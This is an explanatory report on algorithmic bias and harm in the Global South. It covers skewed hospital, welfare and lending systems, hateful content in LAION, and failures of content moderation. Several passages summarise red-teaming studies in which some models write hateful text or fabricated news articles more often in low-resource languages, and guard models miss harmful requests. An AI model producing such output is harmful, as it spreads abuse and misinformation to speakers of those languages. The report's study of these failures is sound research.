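Many pictures showed that the models had not learned a local word or had confused it with a more common one. A prompt for an Ewe surgeon (the Ewe are an ethnic group in Ghana) produced a white man operating on a sheep. The Hindu goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of her traditional instrument, the veena. The prompt "Gods worshipped in India" produced only Hindu images, much as GPT-4 Turbo's stories overrepresented Hindus. Ordinary streets, homes and schools often looked poor and dirty, even when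 the prompt described a high-school physics student.

Students could also choose "Other" as the type of harm and explain it in their own words. Some described problems that standard safety categories, such as violence and sexual content, do not cover. In Punjab they flagged broken mirrors and black cats crossing a road as bad omens. In Ghana they objected to a man waving with his left hand, and to Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, when fishing is taboo. One student in Karnataka expected a child greeting an elder respectfully to touch the elder's feet, but the model drew a handshake.

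These complaints need different remedies. More captioned pictures from Ghana would probably help a model learn who the Ewe are. More data would not help with a picture of a Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple, because the prompt described exactly that, so the developer has to decide whether the model should refuse. Someone also flagged a picture of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque, which other people in the same city might welcome. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how models should respond in such cases.

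Because the students were looking for failures, the collection cannot show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. They were all university students, so they were probably younger and more familiar with Western media than the people around them. Nigerian students left so few written explanations that the researchers excluded them from this part of the analysis.

### Does a model only reflect reality?

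Caste still pushes people into sanitation work in India, and South Africa's townships remain mostly Black. People often object, therefore, that a model which links Dalits to sewage work, or Black South Africans to townships, simply reflects facts. They blame society for these patterns and argue that a model without these links would be less accurate.

The objection has some force against fill-in-the-blank tests, but it often rests on confusing two statistics. In a city with 200,000 Dalits and 1,000 sewer cleaners, 900 of them Dalits, a model that guessed that a sewer cleaner was a Dalit would be right 90% of the time, but one that guessed that a Dalit cleaned sewers would be right only 0.45% of the time. The second statistic is the relevant one when someone enters a Dalit surname and wants a story or a job reference, but a strong association between the words can lead the model to answer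 as if 90% of Dalits cleaned sewers.

Many outputs don't match reality. General castes' share of GPT-4 Turbo's birth stories was 54 percentage points above their share of Uttar Pradesh's population, and the model's wedding stories overstated how common marriage between castes is. Answers to questions such as whose people are smellier can't reflect statistics, because none exist.

It is harder to show that outputs are more skewed than the training data. Seth and colleagues believe they are, because Muslims are 14% of India's population and much text by and about them is online, yet they are almost absent from the stories. That would fit the amplification described earlier, in which a model portrays nearly everyone as belonging to the majority. But nobody outside OpenAI can count the wedding stories in its training data, and upper-caste Hindu weddings may dominate those too, so the comparison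 with the data is an inference, unlike the measured comparison with the population.

Accurate statistics would not justify every use of them either. The correct response to *ImplicitBBQ*'s ambiguous questions is that the text does not contain the answer, whatever the group averages are. When the text did contain the answer, the scores for hidden caste cues fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. A job applicant is therefore probably safer if the employer gives the model a detailed CV than if it gives the model little more than a surname.

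## How past records mislead automated decisions on welfare, credit and policing

Governments, lenders and hospitals use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan or extra care. Much of this software learns from past records to predict an outcome, such as an arrest, a repayment or a hospital bill. Programmers call this recorded outcome the model's *label*. Decision-makers usually care about something the label only approximates, such as whether a person committed a crime, is reliable or is ill. If the approximation is worse for some groups than for others, the result is measurement bias, which can cause allocative harm even when the system predicts the label perfectly.

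Some harmful systems have faults that better training data would not fix. The software may attach a record to the wrong person or apply a bad rule, or the office that uses it may refuse to correct mistakes.

### Medical costs as a label for illness

The best measurement of a bad label comes from the United States, where researchers obtained a commercial system's inputs, its predictions and records of what later happened to the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that selects patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, American health systems apply such programs to about 200 million people a year. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and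 doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

The risk score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and White patients' care $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic, many Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. The developer had left race out of the data, but this did not prevent the bias.

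Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 per illness on patients in one group and $1,500 on those in another, and selects everyone whose predicted cost is at least $6,000. Patients in the first group qualify with three illnesses, while those in the second need four. A more accurate cost model would only apply these unequal thresholds more exactly.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to estimate the size of the disparity. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, so no actual model produced the second figure.

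They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients (%) | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic illnesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

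Training the algorithm to predict illnesses instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients then accounted for less of the spending, which would matter to an insurer that runs the program mainly to save money. So choosing what the algorithm predicts partly means deciding what the program is for.

Doctors' judgment did much less to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

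The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active illnesses than White patients under the old label and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%. The manufacturer could change the label because it had data on patients' illnesses as well as their costs, whereas a police force has no comparable record of the crimes it never noticed.

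### Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta

In March 2018, Microsoft and the government of Salta, a province in northern Argentina, presented a system for predicting teenage pregnancy. The governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that it could identify by name and address, five or six years ahead, a girl who was 86% "predestined" to become pregnant as a teenager.

The data came from a survey of poor neighbourhoods in the provincial capital in 2016 and 2017. *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023) gives a total of just under 300,000 people, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. WIRED's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022) gives a total of 200,000. The data included age, ethnicity, country of origin, disability, neighbourhood, household size and whether the bathroom had hot water. According to *Predictive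 puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023), the ministry did not seek information from boys or men, and apparently collected nothing on contraception, sex education or sexual violence.

LIAA, an applied AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, studied a Microsoft employee's online description of the method. LIAA's *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019) identifies a basic problem with the label, which recorded whether a girl was or had been pregnant at the time of the interview. At best, a model trained on it could guess which girls had already been pregnant. Predicting a pregnancy five years ahead would require information collected five years before the pregnancy. A pregnancy may also change some of the interview answers, for example if a baby or a partner joins the household.

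The pregnancy label was also unreliable because many families hide a teenage pregnancy or end it secretly. LIAA warns that the data may therefore include more pregnancies from some parts of society than from others. A model trained on such data would reflect differences in which families report pregnancies as well as in which girls have them.

The developer's claim of 98.2% accuracy came from a faulty test. Few girls in the data had been pregnant, so the developer's program added slightly altered copies of their records to balance the two groups. It did this before splitting the data at random into one part for training and another for testing. If each original record had nine such copies and 70% of all the records went into training, a test record would have no close match in the training data only about once in 50,000 cases (0.3<sup>9</sup>). The model could score well by memorising the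 training records, so LIAA concludes that nobody can tell how accurate it was.

Urtubey said that the government had identified almost 500 girls it needed to go and find. The system gave the provincial Ministry of Early Childhood a list with a probability for each girl, but Pedace and colleagues report that the province never specified what the ministry would do with the list. There is no official count of girls the system wrongly flagged or pregnancies it prevented.

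The intrusion is better documented. Interviewers visited homes, took photographs and recorded locations. Many of the families were migrants or belonged to Indigenous communities. The director of an Argentine observatory on violence against women told WIRED that the families could not easily refuse, because they relied on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk.

Better data would not have fixed the plan, because even a perfect list prevents no pregnancies unless somebody offers the girls help such as contraception or protection from abuse. Hagerty and colleagues trace the project's focus on poor mothers to an Argentine tradition of monitoring them in the name of improving the population. One of the project's partners was a foundation whose founder campaigned against abortion and contraception. This history doesn't prove why officials built the system, but it may help explain why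 they collected a lot of data about girls' homes but little about how girls become pregnant.

The World Wide Web Foundation reviewed the project in 2018 and urged the ministry to publish a technical report and document the system's effects, but the ministry did neither. *Decolonising AI* (Global Voices, 2020) reports that the system spread to three more Argentine provinces and to La Guajira in Colombia. Officials stopped promoting it after Salta's government changed in 2019. In 2022, WIRED reported that it was still unclear whether the program had ended.

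### Samagra Vedika and the wrong car owner

Samagra Vedika, which the Indian state of Telangana introduced to its food programme in 2016, is mainly a record-matching system. According to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation carried out with Al Jazeera, it searches up to 30 government databases for entries that seem to belong to the same person and combines them into a profile. The state then applies fixed rules that deny a family subsidised food if, for example, it owns a car, runs a shop or has a member with a regular job.

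Databases often spell the same person's name and address differently, so the software uses machine learning to decide whether two entries refer to the same person. It does not learn from past decisions who deserves food, so the label problem in the American hospital program is not the main fault here.

Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, was poor enough to qualify for subsidised rice, which cost one rupee a kilogram, compared with about 40 in the market. In 2021 officials rejected his family's application because software had wrongly matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. While he was dying of cancer, his wife, Bismillah Bee, was trying to prove that they had no car.

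As in face recognition searches, even a small error rate can produce many mistakes in a very large database. If a program compares a man with a million car owners and wrongly links only one in 10 million pairs, he has nearly a 10% chance of being matched with somebody else's car.

It is hard to say how many families lost food because of the software. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) attributes to it the deletion of 2 million ration cards, the documents that entitle a household to cheap food. But the official count of 1.86 million cancellations starts in 2014, two years before the system was introduced. Some cancellations also had nothing to do with matching. The Caravan, an Indian magazine, reports that the state told a court it had cancelled one woman's card because she had not collected rations for six months. If that cancellation was wrong, the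 fault lay in the rule, which perfect software would also have applied.

In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered officials to check the cancelled cards in the field. By July, families had submitted 491,899 applications and the state had processed 205,734. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. If the rest had the same approval rate, about 37,000 households in total would have got their cards back.

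This 7.5% covers cards cancelled for any reason, so it is not the software's error rate. Some families may have become eligible only later, but officials may also have repeated the original mistakes, and families who did not apply are not counted. The Pulitzer Center contrasts the figure with the state's claim that the software attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, but the two figures measure different things. The recheck is good evidence that thousands of eligible families had no card, but it doesn't show how many of them the matching software excluded.

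The lack of a working appeal made the errors much worse. The state cancelled cards without notice and left families to prove that they were eligible. With help from a charity, Bee traced the car's real owner through its registration number. Officials admitted the mistake, then rejected her again, saying her family's income was too high, which the investigation found was also untrue. Officials were allowed to overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but they often sided with it. Maher Bee, another woman whose family the software had wrongly listed as owning a car, won a court ruling in November 2023 that she was eligible, but she still had to wait for the state to issue new cards.

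Telangana's officials defend the system as a cure for corruption under the old one, in which inspectors decided who was poor. The national auditor's *Performance Audit of Direct Benefit Transfer Scheme ‘Aasara Pensions in Telangana’* did find that 32 of the 480 pensioners surveyed were ineligible by their own account. But wrongly cancelling a ration card can leave a family short of food, which is more serious than the state losing a little money on a wrongly paid pension. David Nolan of Amnesty International told the investigation that governments also have to justify what such systems cost, which encourages them to look for more fraud even if that means more false accusations.

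Outsiders cannot easily check the balance Telangana struck because the state refused to release the source code, saying that the company that built the system had rights over the code. Amnesty International (2024) describes such systems as extremely hard to investigate without transparency or regulation.

### What has happened to these records since

The state was still using the same technology when it invited new applications in January 2024, South First reported. A new round of cards began in January 2025 but had made little progress by April, according to Telangana Today (2025). The chief minister later announced that the state had distributed 560,000 new cards, South First reports. That total does not show how many went to families whom the software had wrongly excluded.

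Officials have also repurposed their databases. In September 2025, Telangana's chief electoral officer confirmed in a letter that names and photographs collected for voter registration had been used for other purposes. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, found that by 2019 the state had used them in a face recognition tool for checking pensioners' eligibility. If the tool failed to recognise a pensioner, their pension could be interrupted.

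Since August 2026, Telangana's High Court has been hearing a challenge to using a certificate based on ration-card data as proof of eligibility to vote. Telangana Today's *Telangana HC takes up plea on Family Register Certificate* (2026) reports that the petitioners consider this unconstitutional. The case is not about an algorithm, but a family wrongly removed from the ration records might also find it harder to get this certificate.

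In another state, Haryana, the family database listed thousands of living people as dead, and they lost their pensions, according to The Reporters' Collective. Correct matching would not have helped them, because the false entries were in their own records.

### Loans and patrols

Lending apps often serve people with no bank records, so they look for other signs of reliability. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) describes apps that judged Indian borrowers by their text messages, calls and social networks. Signs of good credit included phoning one's parents every day, having more than 58 contacts and playing car-racing games. These habits may predict repayment among middle-class men, about whom the apps have plenty of data, but they are little help in predicting whether a woman who shares a phone with her family will repay.

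The repayment label can also be attached to the wrong person. Microfinance studies show that women have high repayment rates, but a researcher interviewed for the paper had found women borrowing in male relatives' names because they expected the apps to score women lower. When these women repaid, the records credited the men. A model retrained on those records would learn to rate men as reliable partly because of loans that women repaid.

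A lender also has repayment records only for the people it approved. If an app rejects everyone with few contacts, its records will never show that many of them would have repaid. The lender could find out by approving a random sample of these applicants, but would have to accept some losses.

Policing has a similar problem, because the police mostly record crime where they look for it. If two districts have equal crime but 60% of patrols go to the first, and arrests are proportional to patrols, the first district will supply 60% of the arrests. A system that assigns patrols in proportion to past arrests will send 60% of them there again, and the new arrests will make that split look correct. If the system sends every patrol to the district with more arrests, the second district's crime will disappear from the data.

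In India, some of this information comes from the public through safety apps, where users mark places as dangerous. The apps pass area scores to the police, and these scores partly reflect whom the users fear. Several people interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues worried that the mainly middle-class users marked Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe, which could bring heavier patrols there.

The evidence on lending and policing is much weaker than the evidence on the hospital program. It is mostly experts' accounts, with no count of women refused loans or of people stopped by extra patrols. These accounts make the mechanism believable but cannot show how much harm it does.

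### Why American fairness methods may fail in India

Sambasivan and colleagues, who worked at Google, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers familiar with marginalised communities in India. They argue that the usual methods for making a model fair depend on conditions that hold better in the United States than in India.

One such method, called *equal opportunity*, requires a model to approve the same share of deserving people in every group. For a loan, it compares

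share approved among those in group *A* who would repay = share approved among those in group *B* who would repay

Checking a lending system for bias requires a record of each applicant's group and reliable data on who would repay. In India both are often missing. Interviewees said that employment, education and imprisonment data broken down by caste and other groups were not publicly available. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias in the hospital program only because patients had stated their race. Researchers could not have repeated the study for caste in an Indian hospital that used the same program but did not record patients' caste.

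Researchers can try to guess a person's group from proxies, but these differ from the ones used in the United States. A postcode is a weaker guide to caste or class where slums stand beside expensive houses. Skin tone is also a weaker guide to a person's group than it is to race in the United States. Surnames are often, but not always, more informative. Possessions also indicate different things about wealth across India. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village.

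When auditors have to guess which group people belong to, wrong guesses make discrimination look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 70% of one group and 50% of another group of equal size, and a surname test puts a quarter of each group in the wrong one. The measured approval rates will be 65% and 55%, a gap of 10 points instead of 20.

A more basic assumption is that each record corresponds to one person. In India, women borrow phones, people change their numbers often, and male heads of household answer surveys for women. Migrant workers may have no fixed address. Adjusting a model's scores by group cannot fix a record that mixes up two people.

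Sambasivan and colleagues propose building on India's own ideas of justice. Nearly all their interviewees mentioned reservations, the constitutional quotas for disadvantaged groups in areas such as public education and jobs. A quota doesn't rely on a model's prediction of merit, so it avoids some label problems. But people must still prove which group they belong to, and the researchers note that the poorest often lack documents.

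They do not test any fairness method on Indian data, so their conclusion that these methods may fail rests on experience. Some of the difficulties, such as missing group records, also occur in rich countries. One American fix may work quite well in India. Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the hospital program's bias by changing the label it was trained to predict, without using race in the predictions. An Indian lender could similarly credit repayments to the woman who made them, if it could find out who she was. Without group records, though, it could not measure how much this helped.

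Their strongest argument concerns what happens after a decision. Interviewees described automated systems that had replaced the local officials who used to help people with problems, so a village might not know why its welfare payments had stopped or whom to ask. Equal error rates would not solve this. Bismillah Bee would still have had no card even if Samagra Vedika had passed a common test of fairness by wrongly removing the same share of families from every caste and religion.

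## Toxic content and the filters meant to stop it

A chatbot or image generator may produce abuse because its training data contained abuse, and deleting that material helps. It may also do so because its developers lacked the examples of abuse they needed to prevent it. Somebody has to collect and label insults in Tigrinya, for instance, before developers can build a filter that recognises them or train a model not to write them. Social media companies use similar filters on what people post, so a shortage of examples can also expose users to abuse written by other people.

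### Abuse in collections of captioned pictures

LAION-400M is a collection of about 414 million captioned pictures taken from Common Crawl and released in 2021. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reports that searching it for everyday words such as "Indian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") returned pictures from pornographic websites.

The search tool might have been at fault, so the researchers also counted captions. Of the 34,516 captions that contained "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, 34.1% had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the text or the picture's web address. The share for "Latina" was 28.2%. The collection's makers had estimated that less than 1% of it was unsafe.

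The two percentages may be too high. If the count included parts of words, "hot" would also match "photo", which is common in web addresses. But the share for "nun" was only 16.4%, so false matches probably can't explain the whole figure for "Desi". An image generator trained on such pairs could learn to sexualise South Asian women even when the user asks for an ordinary portrait.

For a later audit, *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, a successor with about 2 billion English captions. The detector rated 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-2B-en captions as hateful. At the second rate, it would rate about 8 million captions in the whole of LAION-2B-en as hateful. Birhane and colleagues conclude that making datasets bigger makes them more hateful.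 But the makers had also loosened the CLIP filter that checks whether captions match their pictures, so size may not be the cause.

The makers supplied a classifier to remove unsafe material, but it checked only the pictures. About 6% of the captions for the pictures it flagged were hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. Since it flagged few pictures, these figures imply that removing the flagged pictures and their captions would leave roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions in place. Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied harmless pictures.

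All of these counts depend on a detector that makes mistakes. It gave a hate score of 0.902 out of 1 to a caption complaining that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, a complaint many people would call hostile but ordinary politics. The audits are also out of date, because LAION-2B-en was withdrawn with the rest of LAION-5B, and outsiders cannot repeat the audits on the leading laboratories' private collections.

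Web text has the same problem, though estimates of its extent vary. Birhane and colleagues cite a study that estimated hate speech at 4% to 5% of a Common Crawl sample, or nearly 18% if every page with at least one hateful phrase is counted. The problem can be worse in small languages. In one dataset of translated sentences, up to 24% of the English–Oromo pairs were pornographic.

### What models write in different languages

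Refusal training carries over only partly to low-resource languages, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026). One likely reason is that most of the human judgments used in that training are in a few big languages. Azime and colleagues similarly note in their report on the readiness of African languages that most safety research has focused on English.

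Dan and colleagues describe a 2024 test with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, in which models tended to write more toxic text in languages with fewer resources. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) found the same pattern in languages spoken in Singapore. In several languages, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model produced hateful output at least 49.53% of the time, though the tests were designed to provoke it and an ordinary user would see far less. Llama 3.1 was also very toxic in Chinese, so a model can be unsafe even in a language with plenty of data.

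The newest measurements cover harmful requests in general, not only requests for abuse. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested models in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Twi and Wolof. They used an AI model to write situations set in particular countries, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Native speakers labelled the requests and corrected the translations. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then rated the answers from 0 to 100.

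| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

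The gap between English and the African languages is about 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. As with exam questions, the gap is nearly gone in the best models but not in the small ones that anyone can download. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores may be high partly because a model from the same company did the scoring, but this would not explain the differences among the other five models.

Weak models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. Azime and colleagues call this *incidental non-assistance*. A test that counted every useless answer as a refusal would rate such a model as safe in Hausa, but it could become more dangerous as its Hausa improved.

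A model can recognise harmful requests and still give unsafe answers. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, which developers adapted to African languages, had an F1 score of 90.6 for sorting requests into safe and unsafe, but its own answers scored only 55.1 for safety.

### False claims about poorer countries

Developers also train models not to write convincing articles about things that never happened. For *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (April 2026), Khan, Dogan and colleagues collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had shown to be false. They turned these into 440 templates in which they could change the country, city or person, and used them to test Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 Meta model, on 195 countries in eight languages.

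In English, the model wrote the false article in 83.3% of cases for Eswatini and 82.0% for Yemen, compared with 65.9% for the United Kingdom and 65.6% for the United States. Across all countries, the rate tended to fall as the Human Development Index rose (a correlation of −0.35), and the index accounted for about 12% of the variation between countries. The correlation was stronger in French (−0.42) but not statistically significant in Nepali, Farsi or Urdu.

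Missing training data could explain this pattern. In English, the model wrote 77.4% of the false articles about countries but only 40.7% of those about public figures. It may be more cautious about names that appear often in its training data, which probably contains far less about public figures in Eswatini than about those in Britain. Khan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their results on language are less consistent. Native speakers checked a smaller set of answers and found that Llama had written more than 97% of the articles requested in Nepali, regardless of region, while the rates were lowest in English. Software judged the large run, where the rate for claims about countries was 61.6% in Farsi and 73.9% in Urdu, both lower than in English. The software agreed with people about 90% of the time, and its errors may have differed between languages.

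GPT-4o, also an older model, wrote fewer false articles in Igbo than in most other languages. Khan and colleagues suspect that it refused because its Igbo was poor, much like the weak models in *AfriGuard*. Even the lowest rates in English were high, so Americans and Britons had only somewhat better protection. A false English article about Yemen may do its damage among foreign readers, so these rates do not show how much misinformation Yemenis encounter.

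### The two errors of a toxicity classifier

A toxicity classifier can leave abuse up or remove harmless speech. The second error often affects the people whom the filter should protect, because they write about their own group and quote the insults they receive. Suppose a website gets 10,000 posts a day, and 1,000 of them are harmless posts by members of a minority that is often a target of abuse. These invented numbers show what a filter might do:

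| Posts | Total | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Harmless, by members of the minority | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Harmless, by everyone else | 8,900 | 178 | 8,722 |

The filter classifies 97% of posts correctly, but it leaves up 30% of the abuse, and only a fifth of the posts it removes are abusive. It also removes harmless posts by the minority five times as often as harmless posts by other people. Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging whether a filter works, because a filter that removed nothing would classify 99% of these posts correctly.

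As in face recognition, moving the cut-off reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires better training examples, including harmless posts that contain words the classifier associates with abuse.

*Think Outside the Data* (2025) describes companies that let harmful posts spread in many countries of the Global South while removing legitimate political and cultural posts there. Filters that look for single words are prone to both errors, since they miss threats made in polite language and flag victims who repeat a slur.

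Developers who have no classifier for a language sometimes translate posts into English and run an English classifier on the translation. This can work fairly well, but Dan and colleagues warn that translation can hide an insult or introduce one. Many people also mix languages, or write one in another's script. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that most safety tests contain no such text, so a filter that passes tests in both Hindi and English may still fail on the mix of the two that people in Delhi type.

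Chatbot developers use similar programs, called guard models, to screen users' requests. *AfriGuard* found that some guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard models, mostly missed harmful requests in African languages, while others mostly flagged harmless ones. Khan and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of their false claims in English, 50.3% in Urdu and 9.1% in Igbo. Igbo speakers clearly got less protection. The Urdu figure is harder to interpret because the guard may flag more of everything in Urdu, and the researchers did not test it on true claims.

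### Hate speech in 15 African languages

The largest effort to supply the missing examples for Africa is *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tweets from 2012 to 2023 in Algerian and Moroccan Arabic, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers trained native speakers who knew the local culture to label the tweets, because the usual websites for hiring annotators had hardly anyone who spoke these languages. For most tweets, three or four people each decided whether the tweet was hateful, abusive or neither. To count as hateful, a tweet had to attack people for something such as their ethnicity, religion or politics.

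Collecting the tweets showed why lists of banned words work badly. The researchers searched for words that native speakers considered abusive, but most of the Hausa tweets they found were harmless. *Aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A filter that removed every tweet containing it would mainly remove tweets in which northerners greet each other.

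The best system was a small model trained on all 15 languages, with an average F1 score of 78.2. GPT-4o scored about 62 with instructions alone and about 71 with 20 labelled examples. The best open model prompted without examples scored about 37. All these models are now old, but the comparison shows how much a few local examples can help.

Some results are much worse than the averages suggest. For the hateful tweets alone, the small model scored 88.3 in Swahili and 11.8 in Yoruba. The amount of data alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. Swahili had 3,974 hateful tweets and Yoruba only 150, but Zulu had just 147 and the model scored 79.6 there. Hatred may take more varied forms in the Yoruba tweets, or the low score may partly be chance, since it comes from a single training run. GPT-4o did much better in Yoruba (53.0) but much worse in Hausa (40.8, compared with the small model's 72.8),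 so a company that used either system for every language would get poor results in at least one of them.

Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models trained on their data to remove posts automatically. They recommend leaving the decision to people who speak the language.

### Ordinary tweets are harder

Researchers usually test hate speech detectors on tweets they chose because they were likely to be hateful, so hate speech is much rarer on Twitter than in these tests. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled every tweet, and on average only 0.7% were hateful.

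They then had publicly available detectors rank the tweets from most to least likely to be hateful. Their measure, average precision, is 100% if every hateful tweet ranks above every other tweet, and about 0.7% if the order is random. The detectors averaged 9.4%. They had scored 40% on collections built by researchers and 87.2% on a set of specially written test sentences. *AfriHate*'s scores would probably also drop on a random sample of tweets. Many of the tweets the detectors got wrong were rude but not hateful, and others quoted hate speech to criticise it.

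The best detectors averaged 23.1% for five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Scores by country don't follow this pattern. They were 42.9% for India, 30.9% for Nigeria, 12.3% for the United States and 9.1% for Kenya. High scores are easier to get where hate is more common, as it was in India, and the Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

Languages and countries with more labelled examples did not get significantly better results. It mattered more whether the examples covered the groups that people actually attacked, and how well they did so had a correlation of 0.76 with the detectors' scores. Much of the hatred in American tweets was political, for example, but few datasets cover political hatred. With only 12 samples, this evidence is suggestive at best, but it is a reason to ask people in Nairobi which groups Kenyans insult online before paying for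 another 10,000 examples.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that people have to check what such detectors flag. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have to read at least a tenth of all tweets, which is 19,300 a day for Kenya and 5.1 million a day for English. Platforms' private detectors may do better, but even a good detector is of limited use without moderators to read what it flags.

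### Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia

From August 2017, Myanmar's security forces drove more than 730,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. According to TIME, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a "useful instrument" for vilifying the Rohingya in a country where, for most users, it was the internet. Later that year, Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, published a report it had commissioned and admitted that it had not done enough.

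*The Social Atrocity*, a 2022 Amnesty International investigation, found that in mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin. Meta never disclosed how many it had during the violence of 2017. According to ThePrint, one investigation cited by Amnesty counted five in April 2018. In June 2018, the company said it had hired dozens.

Amnesty International (2023) found many of the same failures in Ethiopia during the war of 2020 to 2022. It concluded that Meta had not adequately curbed posts advocating hatred and violence against Tigrayans, and had contributed to serious human rights abuses against them. Moderators in Nairobi handled Amharic, Tigrinya, Oromo, Somali and several other African languages, according to Foxglove's *2nd Petitioners Supporting Affidavit* (2022), a statement by someone suing Meta in Kenya. The statement does not give the number of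 moderators for each language. Facebook automatically detected hate speech in only about 40 languages at the time, according to *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020).

### Data, staff and the ranking of posts

Labelled data in Burmese and Tigrinya were possible to get, so a lack of data alone does not explain these failures. With about 5,000 labelled tweets in each language, *AfriHate*'s small model scored between 78 and 85 on hateful tweets in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. Those scores would be lower on ordinary posts, but Meta could have paid for far more labels than a group of academics could.

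Companies can also neglect languages that have plenty of data. On X, formerly Twitter, Spanish and Arabic had 7% as many moderators as English in proportion to their posts, and Portuguese had 9%, according to The Media Leader's report on a study of data that platforms must publish under European Union law. YouTube gave most of the languages it covered proportionately more moderators than English, which suggests that X's shortage of moderators was a choice.

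Hateful posts stayed up for lack of moderators, and Facebook's software helped them reach a large audience. The software selects the posts each user sees and favours those likely to get a reaction. More than 70% of the views of one video featuring Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk whom Facebook had banned in 2018, came from the software suggesting it after another video, according to Fortune (2022). Amnesty therefore argues that even well-funded moderation would probably not have been enough.

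Enforcement was also weak across Facebook as a whole. An internal company document from July 2019, quoted in The Diplomat's *Meta Should Pay Reparations to Rohingya Refugees, Rights Group Says* (2022), estimated that Facebook acted on about 2% of the hate speech on its platform, including content in English.

Other evidence for the effect of ranking is weaker. Tonneau and colleagues note that two-thirds of social media users in a UNESCO survey often encountered hate speech, although it makes up less than 1% of tweets, and suggest that recommendations may spread it. But if 0.7% of tweets are hateful, someone who reads 100 random tweets a day has about an even chance of seeing at least one hateful tweet each day. Users would therefore often encounter hate speech even if a platform showed posts in random order. Platforms could measure the effect of ranking directly by turning off recommendations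 for some users and counting the hateful posts they still saw.

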